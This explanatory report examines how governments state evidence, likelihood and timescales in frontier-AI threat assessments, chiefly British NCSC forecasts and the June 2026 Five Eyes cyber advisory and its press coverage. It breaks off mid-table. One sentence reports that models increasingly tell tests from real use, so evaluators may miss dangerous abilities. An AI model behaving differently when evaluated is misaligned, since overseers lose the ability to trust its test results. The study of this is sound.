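# Evidence and Timescales in Government Threat Assessments of Frontier AI

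## What a government threat assessment of frontier AI is

A government threat assessment is an official judgement of who or what could cause harm, by what means, how likely the harm is and how soon it could happen. Since 2023 governments, chiefly those of Britain, the United States and their close allies, have issued a growing number of warnings about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer biology questions and operate a computer, whereas most older systems did one job. Officials worry mainly about cyberattacks, help with making biological or chemical weapons, and AI systems that escape human control.

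The date of a warning about frontier AI matters more than usual because the most advanced systems keep changing. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dated 7 May 2025, defines frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced systems". Developers have since replaced those systems several times.

### What makes a threat

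A capability leads to harm only if someone also wants to do the harm (intent), has a way of reaching the target (opportunity) and finds the target open to the method (vulnerability). British officials include most of these factors in their scoring. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains the 2023 edition of the UK's public register of national risks, departments scoring a malicious risk combine the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of likely targets into one percentage, the chance that a plausible worst case happens at least once in the next two years. *Terrorism threat levels*, from MI5, the UK's domestic security service, lists similar factors for terrorism: capability, intentions, timescale and the available intelligence, which is often fragmentary.

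Usage varies a little. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from a policy research group, separates vulnerability from threat and treats both, along with consequence, as components of risk. Checking every component matters more than how they are classified.

Suppose a criminal gang wants to extort a particular hospital. It downloads a new model that can turn a published flaw in remote-login software into a working attack in ten minutes, which used to take the gang's programmer a week. But the hospital installed the fix last month and took its login page off the public internet. The gang is much more capable and its intent hasn't changed, yet this flaw poses no greater threat to the hospital than before. A nearby clinic that still runs the old version is at serious risk.

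The same new model can therefore change the threat a great deal for one pairing of attacker and target and hardly at all for another. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, sorts attackers into three groups by intent and capability, then estimates the uplift for each group at each stage of an attack. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already have. The NCSC expected novices to gain significantly in phishing, from a low base, and to gain nothing in moving through a network once inside it.

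### The official bodies

The NCSC is the cyber security arm of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists the NCSC among the institute's partners. AISI's nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. The department renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and made it the developers' main government contact for voluntary testing.

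The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and has a cybersecurity directorate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the American intelligence agencies and publishes their joint annual assessment. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), ODNI's current head, Jay Clayton, also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. One official is therefore now responsible for both intelligence about AI and AI policy.

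The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have shared intelligence since soon after the Second World War. Six of their agencies issue joint warnings on cyber security: the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre.

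### Five kinds of document

A headline that begins "Government warns" may be based on a formal intelligence assessment, a technical test report, a public advisory, a political speech or letter, or a scientific synthesis. Each draws on different evidence and follows different rules.

Professional analysts write formal intelligence assessments. In Britain the Joint Intelligence Organisation prepares them for the prime minister and the National Security Council, and senior officials sitting as the Joint Intelligence Committee review and endorse them. The NCSC has its own analysts for cyber threats. All these analysts may use any source, from secret intelligence to academic papers and newspapers, but they must follow written rules that the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment sets for the whole profession (PHIA, 2025). They must resist political pressure. They should distinguish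 inferences based on information from assumptions, and their judgements should be falsifiable, each with a hypothesis, a likelihood in standard terms and a timeframe. The NCSC's 2024 assessment followed the rule on assumptions by stating that it assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI over its two-year period, and that a breakthrough could change the assessment.

PHIA also tells analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment for audit, but the public does not get that version. Readers of the NCSC's published assessments see carefully graded judgements without the evidence for each one, so they have to trust the process.

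The American equivalent is ODNI's Annual Threat Assessment, which Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, described as a survey of every kind of danger to the United States over the coming year. Gabbard, then the Director, presented it to a House committee in March and stressed that she was giving the agencies' assessments, not her own opinions (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). Defense One (2026) noted that AI featured far more prominently than in the two previous editions, though more as a theme than as a separate danger.

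The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is closely related to a threat assessment. It is the public version of an internal assessment of the gravest risks to the country. Under the 2023 edition's method, departments are responsible for the entries and outside experts challenge them. Each entry describes a reasonable worst case for planners, which journalists easily mistake for a prediction. In 2023, officials mentioned AI among the slow, chronic problems. Defence Online (2026) reported that the new edition recognises cyberattacks on water, data and police infrastructure as national risks. All three are part of critical national infrastructure, the systems a country depends on.

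Technical test reports come from bodies such as the AI Security Institute (AISI) and are based mainly on measurements. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 frontier systems. Much of that work consisted of capability evaluations, which are controlled tests of what a model can do rather than of how people are using it. Some evaluations used question sets marked by a computer. Others placed a model on a cyber range, a simulated network where testers can run attacks safely, or compared people working with and without AI help. The tests follow laboratory standards, with repeated runs, comparisons with human experts and margins of error. Outsiders cannot fully check the work because the institute withholds details of its most hazardous tests to prevent misuse.

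A test report of this sort mostly measures capability, which is only one component of threat. AISI wrote that its report "should not be read as a forecast". The UK government went further in its press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, saying that the report was not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". Estimating the level of threat from the scores also requires evidence about intent, opportunity and vulnerability from other sources.

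Agency leaders sign public advisories to prompt action, usually by company boards or the people who run networks. The advisories may draw on classified knowledge without showing it, and they do not have to meet the standards PHIA wrote for assessments. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, gives a timescale of months, not years, but states no likelihood and cites no sources. The timescale may still be right, but a reader cannot tell from the text whether an analyst would have called it "almost certain" or "a realistic possibility".

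Ministers, legislators and agency heads can say what they like in a speech or letter, and are accountable for it only politically. On 17 November 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published a letter in which senators urged Clayton to launch a national effort against AI-enabled cyber threats. They cited a CNN figure on the reach of one software flaw, reports from banks about unauthorised AI agents, recent cyberattacks in Japan, and a security test of a Chinese model by researchers at Cohere, an AI developer that competes with the model's maker. The senators acknowledged that the test had not established deliberate malice. All four items may be sound, but nobody had to grade them against each other before sending the letter.

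Speeches also draw on assessments, and can omit their caveats. The judgement in the 2024 assessment was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks "over the next two years". Later that year, the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, which announced a speech by the centre's chief, stated in the present tense that cyber criminals use AI to do this. It then referred readers to the assessment, but a reporter who copied only that sentence would have presented a forecast as an established fact.

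A scientific synthesis is a review of published studies by researchers. The leading example is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where they also declared that particular risks arise at the frontier of AI. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a group of 75 experts did not take confident views on many questions because scientists had not reached a consensus. More than 100 experts guided the current edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and AISI supplied part of the secretariat. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. Outside specialists, the panel,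 and representatives of civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviewed the drafts. Because the writers relied on published evidence, readers can follow their references, which the public cannot do with an intelligence assessment. Relying on published evidence also causes delay, and the current edition covers only work published before December 2025.

### The evidence dilemma

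All these writers share a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm from AI.

The evidence is stronger for some harms than for others. Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities to be robust. For risks from capabilities that do not exist yet, they had modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Tests can also err in either direction. Good scores often overstate how useful a model is in practice, but models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. Thin evidence is therefore not a reason to assume that a threat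 is either small or large.

How much evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. The Five Eyes agencies asked companies to install security fixes faster, deal with outdated systems and rehearse their response to a breach, and they admitted that none of this was new. If their warning proves premature, the companies will mostly have done overdue maintenance. A law restricting the release of new models would do far more harm if the warning were wrong, and it might be hard to repeal. People with a weak case can also argue that waiting for more evidence is too dangerous. PHIA's demand for a falsifiable judgement with a timeframe gives some protection against this, because others can later check whether the warning was right.

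### The main warnings, 2023 to 2026

The periods in the last column were set in different ways. The NCSC's analysts attached theirs to particular judgements about AI, whereas the American assessment uses a standard period of one year for every danger it covers, and the British risk register uses two years.

| Date | Body | Kind of document | Harm named | Timescale claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cabinet Office | National risk register | Misinformation; loss of economic competitiveness | None for AI |
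| November 2023 | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit | Political declaration | Misuse, loss of control, cyber security risks | None |
| 24 January 2024 | NCSC | Formal intelligence assessment | More cyberattacks, with greater impact | Two years |
| 7 May 2025 | NCSC | Formal intelligence assessment | Critical systems more vulnerable to advanced attackers | By 2027 |
| 18 December 2025 | AI Security Institute | Technical test report | Rising capability in cyber, biology, chemistry and autonomy | None; not a forecast |
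| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues | Scientific synthesis | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, among others | No date; scenarios to 2030 |
| 18 March 2026 | ODNI | Formal intelligence assessment | AI in combat; competition from China, as Defense One reported | The coming year |
| 22 June 2026 | Five Eyes cyber security agencies | Public advisory | Faster, larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks | Months, not years |
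| 14 July 2026 | UK government | National risk register | Cyberattacks on water, data and police infrastructure, with or without AI | Two years, if the 2023 method still applies |
| 17 November 2026 | Senate Commerce Committee | Political letter | AI that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can respond | Already under way |

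## The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the six Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed a three-page statement headed "The AI shift in cyber risk: why leaders must act now". The signatories were Stephanie Crowe for Australia, Rajiv Gupta for Canada, Catriona Robinson for New Zealand, Richard Horne for Britain, and David Imbordino and Nick Andersen for the United States. They wrote for company boards and executives more than for security specialists. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) has the same text as Crowe, Gupta and colleagues' *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the copy that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) posted on its website under "Blog".

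The six officials did not name any AI model or company, but many reporters linked the statement to Anthropic. In April, the company had said its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). Ten days before the statement, the US government had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models.

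### What the officials claimed

The officials mixed claims about the present, forecasts and advice, and backed none of them with a test result, incident or source.

Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) published some support for the claims about the present. It referred readers to its National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026, its Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025-2027 and an advisory on frontier AI. It listed ways attackers already use AI, such as writing more convincing phishing messages, faking voices, and combining several small weaknesses into one attack. It also gave a rough estimate of how much defenders' time had shrunk, "in some cases from days or weeks to hours", but did not describe a case.

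No agency published a basis for the forecast about the coming months, though several had access to frontier models that could have informed it. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) says the centre was using frontier models and talking to vendors who had tested them. US intelligence agencies had early access to Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. Unnamed officials gave Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) a different reason for the urgency, the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models. The signatories may well have known more than they wrote, but using current models gives only limited evidence about the next ones, and outsiders can't check the unnamed officials' explanation.

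| What the officials wrote, in summary | Kind of claim | Published support |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries already use AI to move faster | Present | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's list of uses, with named assessments |
| AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it | Present | The same centre's "days or weeks to hours", without an example |
| Frontier models will exceed industry expectations and transform attack and defence, within months | Forecast | None |
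| New vulnerabilities will emerge and breaches will occur | Forecast | Hardly needed, since both happen constantly |
| Leaders who delay will face growing risk | Forecast | Depends on the claims above |
| Install fixes faster, limit access, isolate or replace old systems, rehearse for incidents | Advice | Long-standing practice |

The main forecast, that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations", is loosely worded even for an advisory. The industry could be the AI developers, the security companies or the businesses whose boards were reading, and these groups probably expected different things. Horne's own analysts at the NCSC follow a stricter rule in formal assessments, where they use the probability yardstick for every judgement or prediction. This British scale ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, and it does not include "anticipated".

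Robinson was a little more specific in New Zealand's press release, where she told organisations to prepare for a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents. Both are countable, but she gave no figure or date for the increase.

### Two uses of "months"

The officials used the word "months" twice, for different things. Near the top, after forecasting that frontier models would transform cyber capabilities, they wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." This meant within months of 22 June 2026. Near the end, they wrote that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", which describes how long an assumption stays valid and could be just as true in 2028.

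For the forecast to be right, new models must do better than the industry expected in June 2026, and their effect on both attack and defence must be large enough to count as a transformation. The officials did not say how to measure either. They also gave no end date. "Not years" could mean less than one year, which would set the deadline at June 2027, or less than two, which would set it at June 2028. It is also unclear whether, by then, a developer should have finished a model, released it to the public, or seen criminals use it, and these events can be far apart.

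As written, the forecast is very hard to prove false. A testable version might read: "It is highly likely that by June 2027 attackers will exploit half of all newly published serious flaws within a day." This version has a hypothesis, a likelihood and a timeframe, as the rules for British intelligence analysts require.

Horne's other remarks slightly clarify what "months" meant. On 17 June, five days before the statement, Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reported his view that hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. The two timescales would be consistent if "months" referred to what models can do and 2028 to what attackers do with them at scale. On that reading, the June statement did not predict mass attacks within months.

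The evidence since then fits this reading. In November, British officials cited a surge in the number of flaws that software makers were finding as proof that the transformation had begun (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne's example was Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, whose core project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. This is good evidence that defenders can now find flaws much faster, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Horne spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* gave a timescale of two years for AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure. More than four months after Robinson's advice to New Zealanders, the increase in incidents had not yet happened, at least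 in Britain.

By December the NCSC was writing of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability*. The June forecast's claim about capability therefore looks much better than it would have if progress had stalled. But the officials set no measure in advance, which left them free to choose one afterwards, and the number of flaws found by software makers was a convenient choice.

The sentence about assumptions makes a much weaker claim. Suppose a manufacturer allows itself 14 days to install security fixes because attackers have usually needed longer than that to turn a published flaw into a working attack. If a new model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the manufacturer's assumption is wrong even if nobody attacks it. Because the officials wrote "can become outdated", one such case is enough to make them right, and refuting them would require showing that no assumption ever expires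 so quickly. The claim is almost certainly true, but it was probably true before frontier AI as well, since one newly discovered flaw can ruin a company's plans overnight.

The weaker claim is still useful, because it gives a board reason to review its assumptions every few months instead of once a year. Measurements of how fast AI improves, such as the AI Security Institute's doubling times, support it more directly than they support a countdown. The Australian Signals Directorate, the parent body of one of the six agencies, kept only this claim in its website summary of the statement, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026).

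### From the statement to the headlines

The gravest outcome the officials mentioned was a breach that escalates into "major operational and financial crises". They mentioned it to explain how preparation helps prevent such an outcome. They did not write that AI could bring down a government, and the word "government" appears in their statement only in the names of agencies.

The Guardian's first version of the story nevertheless began with AI models "capable of taking down governments and businesses" that were "mere months away". A forum post from the same day, highplainsdem's *AI models that can take down governments and business months away* (2026), preserves that version. The newspaper later toned it down, and the revised story, Basford Canales's *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away*, refers instead to devastating new cyberattacks. By then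 the original wording had spread. The Decoder repeated it and credited the Guardian. The Russian state broadcaster RT used almost the same phrase in a story carried by the Philippine Times as *AI months away from taking down governments*. Someone shared CISA's own page on a link-sharing site under a title about "taking down governments and businesses", although the text below it contained no such claim. Two days after the statement, Axios still reported that the agencies had warned of AI "capable of crippling governments and businesses".

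In the statement, the officials used "months" to describe what models can do compared with expectations, but these stories apply it to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would also require intent, opportunity and vulnerability, and the officials gave no timescale for any of these.

Other outlets changed the forecast in different ways:

- Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, reported that the dangerous models were months from public release. The officials had not mentioned release.
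- Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) put the attacks themselves in the future, although the officials had written that adversaries were already using AI.
- CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* has a headline that suggests defences in general will stop working.
- Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, described attacks that "could overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses".

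Some coverage was more careful. The Straits Times reported that AI would outpace cybersecurity norms within months, which is close to the warning's sentence about assumptions, and interest.co.nz's *'We must act swiftly'* mostly quoted the warning. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's sober client summary, *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), said advanced models were "likely to increase cyber risk" over the coming months, but "likely" is a probability term, and the officials had not used one.

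### Why the advice may be sound anyway

A fair test of an advisory is whether following it helps readers. The familiar precautions in this one, such as faster software fixes and tighter control over who can log in, also protect against attackers who don't use AI.

Olivia Shen, who directs a technology programme at the University of Sydney's United States Studies Centre, defended the warning, telling CNN in a report carried by Scripps News that breaches were bound to happen and it was important to prepare now. She said small and medium-sized businesses that had spent too little on security would be "like sitting ducks". Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models it has not released, which would be a reason not to wait for public proof. This is possible, but it is a guess that outsiders cannot check.

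Raphael Satter was less impressed in Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026), calling the statement "light on details" and noting that it mostly restated core advice. Both views can be correct, because a company can have good reason to follow poorly evidenced advice if it is easy enough to follow.

The break-even rule makes this exact. A measure is worth taking, on average, if

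p × (loss avoided) > cost

where p is the probability of an attack during the period the measure covers, and the loss avoided is the part of the damage that the measure would prevent. Suppose a successful attack would cost a company £20m, and a £1m security programme would halve that. The loss avoided is £10m. The programme pays for itself if p is more than £1m ÷ £10m, or 10%. If p is 5%, the expected saving is only £500,000 and the company loses on the deal. If p is 20%, it saves £2m for its £1m.

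The company only needs to know whether p is above or below 10%. If it already faced a 15% chance of attack before anyone had heard of Mythos, the programme was already worth buying, and the June statement changes nothing, though it may get the board's attention. The statement matters most to a company whose risk has risen from, say, 6% to 12%. But the officials gave no probabilities, so such a company can't learn from them that its risk now exceeds 10%.

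The threshold rises with the price of the measure relative to the damage it prevents, as these invented figures for the same company show:

| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided in an attack | Worth it if an attack is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing urgent fixes faster | £50,000 | £5m | 1% |
| The security programme above | £1m | £10m | 10% |
| Replacing all outdated systems | £6m | £12m | 50% |

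A vague warning from well-placed officials may persuade a board that its risk is above 1%, but it is far too weak to show that the risk is above 50%. More expensive measures need stronger evidence, so the June statement alone supports only the cheap ones.

The rule makes two simplifications that set the threshold for acting too high. First, it treats a £20m loss as twenty times as bad as a £1m loss, but a company that a £20m loss would bankrupt may sensibly pay extra to avoid it, as people do when they insure a house. Second, it counts only the company's own losses. A breach at a payroll firm also hurts every employer that uses the firm, so the threshold is lower for society than for the firm. This is one good reason for governments to press companies to do more than they would otherwise choose to.

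### Objections to warning this way

The rule compares a measure with doing nothing, but security teams have limited money and staff. If the £1m programme displaces other work that would have saved £1.5m on average, its real cost is £1.5m and the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. Hurried fixes can also break systems, which matters most in factories and hospitals, where interruptions are expensive. The officials noted that operational systems often have long update cycles, but did not discuss the cost of shortening them.

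Repeated warnings may wear readers out. Piracy Monitor's *"Five Eyes" security agencies want closer scrutiny to AI* said that people had been issuing similar statements for years, about everything from professional sport to the electrical grid, but that this did not make the new one unimportant. A director who has been told to "act now" every year has little reason to treat the latest warning differently. The harm comes later, when readers discount a warning that may be much better founded, so no break-even calculation today includes it. Agencies could reduce this harm by giving each warning an end date and reporting afterwards whether they had been right.

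People may also use the statement to argue for measures it does not support. The officials asked for no new law and no limits on AI models, but "the timeline is not years, it is months" is easy to quote in favour of either, particularly for someone who has read only the headlines. Shen herself wanted "a few more guardrails" to keep these abilities from criminals and hostile states while defenders benefit from them.

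Restrictions on models are hard to justify with the break-even rule because they can harm the people they are supposed to protect. Scripps News reported that in June dozens of security researchers, entrepreneurs and executives signed an open letter to the Trump administration, which called it "essential" for security teams to find and fix flaws in their own software faster than adversaries could. If a restriction takes the best tools away from those teams while attackers turn to foreign models, the loss avoided could be negative, and then no probability of attack would justify the measure. To defend a restriction, a government would need evidence of how much it hinders attackers and how much it hinders defenders, and the Five Eyes statement provides neither.

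## How intelligence agencies state likelihood, and how their AI forecasts have turned out

The Five Eyes officials gave company boards no probability to weigh against the cost of acting. Analysts who write a formal intelligence assessment must give a probability, in words from a fixed scale, and usually a date. The NCSC has published such judgements about AI since January 2024, and enough of their dates have passed to compare the judgements with what happened.

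### How analysts reach a judgement

A minister might ask whether criminals will use AI to attack Britain's water supply. The analyst first has to turn this into a question whose answer can be checked, perhaps, "Before the end of 2027, will criminals using AI-written malware cut off water to at least 10,000 British homes?" This more precise question leaves out the theft of a water company's customer records by a gang, which the minister may also have had in mind.

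ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires American analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, whether secret or public. If nine news stories about AI malware all repeat one security company's blog post, the analyst has only one source, and that company may benefit from reports of the threat because it sells protection against malware.

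The analyst fills the gaps with assumptions. These might be that gangs will still be able to get capable models in 2027, and that water companies will keep their pump controls separate from their office computers. If the second assumption is wrong, the answer changes completely, so the reader needs to know that the analyst made it.

The analyst also has to consider alternatives, such as that gangs might avoid the water supply because cutting it off would attract the police without bringing in more money. Many agencies teach a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which the analyst lists the rival explanations and looks for the one with the least evidence against it. The method may not help much. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) gave a probability problem to 50 intelligence analysts, some of whom had just trained in the method, and the trained group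 did slightly worse than the others. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts helped far more, reducing the error by 61%.

The analyst waits until this point to choose a likelihood and decide how well founded it is. Colleagues and senior officials then challenge the draft. In the United States, ODNI's *ICD 203* also requires every intelligence agency to run a regular programme that evaluates its products against the standards. Reviewers can quickly tell whether an analyst argued well from good sources, but they can't know whether the forecast was right until its date has passed.

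### Why the words have numbers

The practice of assigning numerical odds to words of likelihood goes back to Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled a 1951 estimate in which he and his colleagues had called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent said he thought the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 in favour and the highest was 80 to 20.

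Kent proposed a scale that put "probable" at about 75% and "almost certain" at about 93%, each with a margin on either side. Many of his colleagues disliked it, and common scales took hold only decades later, after the failed 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons had discredited looser ways of stating likelihood. Britain now uses the probability yardstick, which appears in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). According to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, everyone in the British all-source assessment profession uses it.

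| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
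| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British and American scales look similar but sometimes describe the same probability differently. A 40% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one, and most readers would find the British phrase more alarming. This is awkward for the two allies when they issue joint warnings. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who estimates a 78% chance must round it down to "likely" or up to "highly likely".

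*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of rounding on 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics. Replacing each number with the middle of a verbal band like those above made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the American scale should be revised to make it more useful to readers and easier for analysts. Analysts could instead print the number itself. The usual objection is that "63%" looks like a measurement, when an analyst's figure for something like AI malware is mostly informed opinion.

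### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Analytic confidence is how well founded a judgement is, which is separate from how likely the event is. If you had tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads, you would give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss with high confidence. You would also give 50% for a bent coin you had never tossed, but with low confidence. Ten heads in a row should then change your estimate a lot for the bent coin but hardly at all for the first.

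Someone who has to act on an assessment needs to know both how likely a risk is and how confident the agency is in that judgment. If a risk is "likely" with high confidence, there is little point in waiting, but with low confidence it may be worth gathering more intelligence first or choosing measures that are easy to reverse.

People often confuse confidence with likelihood. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" sounds like a bigger chance than "an attack is likely", though the probability is the same. ODNI's directive therefore prohibits American analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts have a separate set of confidence ratings, which PHIA presents alongside the yardstick, saying the two describe "different but related aspects of uncertainty". Critics of separating the two say the distinction is blurred, because the same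 things, such as the quality of the sources, affect both likelihood and confidence, and because American agencies define confidence levels in different ways.

The NCSC's 2024 and 2025 assessments of AI use many likelihood terms but give no confidence ratings. A reader can see that the NCSC thought something "highly likely", but not how easily new evidence might have changed that judgement. The closest thing to a rating is in the May 2025 assessment, where the NCSC warned that AI was changing fast and added, "Technical surprise is likely." On the yardstick, this means a 55–75% chance that the NCSC would be surprised, though it did not define "surprise".

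### What the NCSC forecast

In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. It thought that more sophisticated uses of AI were "highly likely" to be open only to attackers with good training data, expertise and money, and that more advanced uses were "unlikely" before 2025. It saw a "realistic possibility" that some highly capable states had enough malware to train a model to write malware that evades security filters. For all these judgements, the NCSC assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI, which it defined as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society.

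In May 2025, it extended its view to 2027. Five of its six key judgements contain the words "almost certainly", mostly attached to broad claims, for example that keeping up with frontier AI would be critical to security for a decade. The NCSC was more cautious about specific developments:

- It called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027, because skilled attackers would need to stay involved.
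- It saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.
- It thought AI would "almost certainly" shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, which had already shrunk to days.
- It gave a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences did not improve or improved late.

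Tech Monitor quoted Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the assessment, as saying that AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of cyberattacks. This overstated the assessment's certainty by omitting "almost certainly". Tech Monitor's reporter understated it, writing that AI tools would "likely" help attackers exploit known flaws, when the NCSC had written "almost certainly".

In a June 2026 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, Horne forecast that attackers would use AI to exploit old technology at scale by 2028. Accounts differ on how likely he called this. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* and Computer Weekly both report "likely", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* reports "highly likely". The midpoints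 of those bands are 20 percentage points apart. Accounts also differ on when the NCSC's 200-odd incidents affecting critical infrastructure took place. RUSI says the year to May 2026, and Computer Weekly says the first five months of 2026. A full year is much more plausible, because the NCSC supported only 337 incidents of every kind in the twelve months to August.

In its November 2026 Annual Review, the NCSC made the firmest forecast so far, judging it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware by 2028. It also considers it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by then, Constantin (2026) reported in *NCSC annual review*. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, describes AI as "unlikely" to fundamentally change what hostile groups want and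 "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient. In the accompanying formal assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), the NCSC still expects attackers mainly to speed up existing techniques rather than hand whole attacks to autonomous systems, according to O'Sullivan (2026) in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*.

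This time the NCSC itself left "highly likely" out of its press release's headline, "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) uses "will" in the headline and "likely" in the summary beneath it. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), a Reuters story, uses "must expect" in the headline but gives "highly likely" further down. The same judgement therefore reached the public as a certainty, as a probability of 55–75% ("likely") and as one of 80–90% ("highly likely"), depending on how far people read.

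The date also shifted, from "by 2028" in the assessment to "within two years" in the press release. "By 2028" could mean before 1 January 2028, less than 14 months after the review came out, or before the end of 2028, nearly 26 months after. "Within two years" falls between the two, so an attack in October 2028 would fit the press release but might come too late for the assessment to be right.

### How the forecasts compare with events

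In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government published *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*. Officials expected generative AI to amplify existing risks more than it created new ones. They also expected risks to political systems to grow until they were as significant as those from cyber crime. In January 2024, the National Crime Agency judged it "unlikely" that another kind of cyber crime would replace ransomware that year, according to the NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*.

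| Forecast | Likelihood term | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
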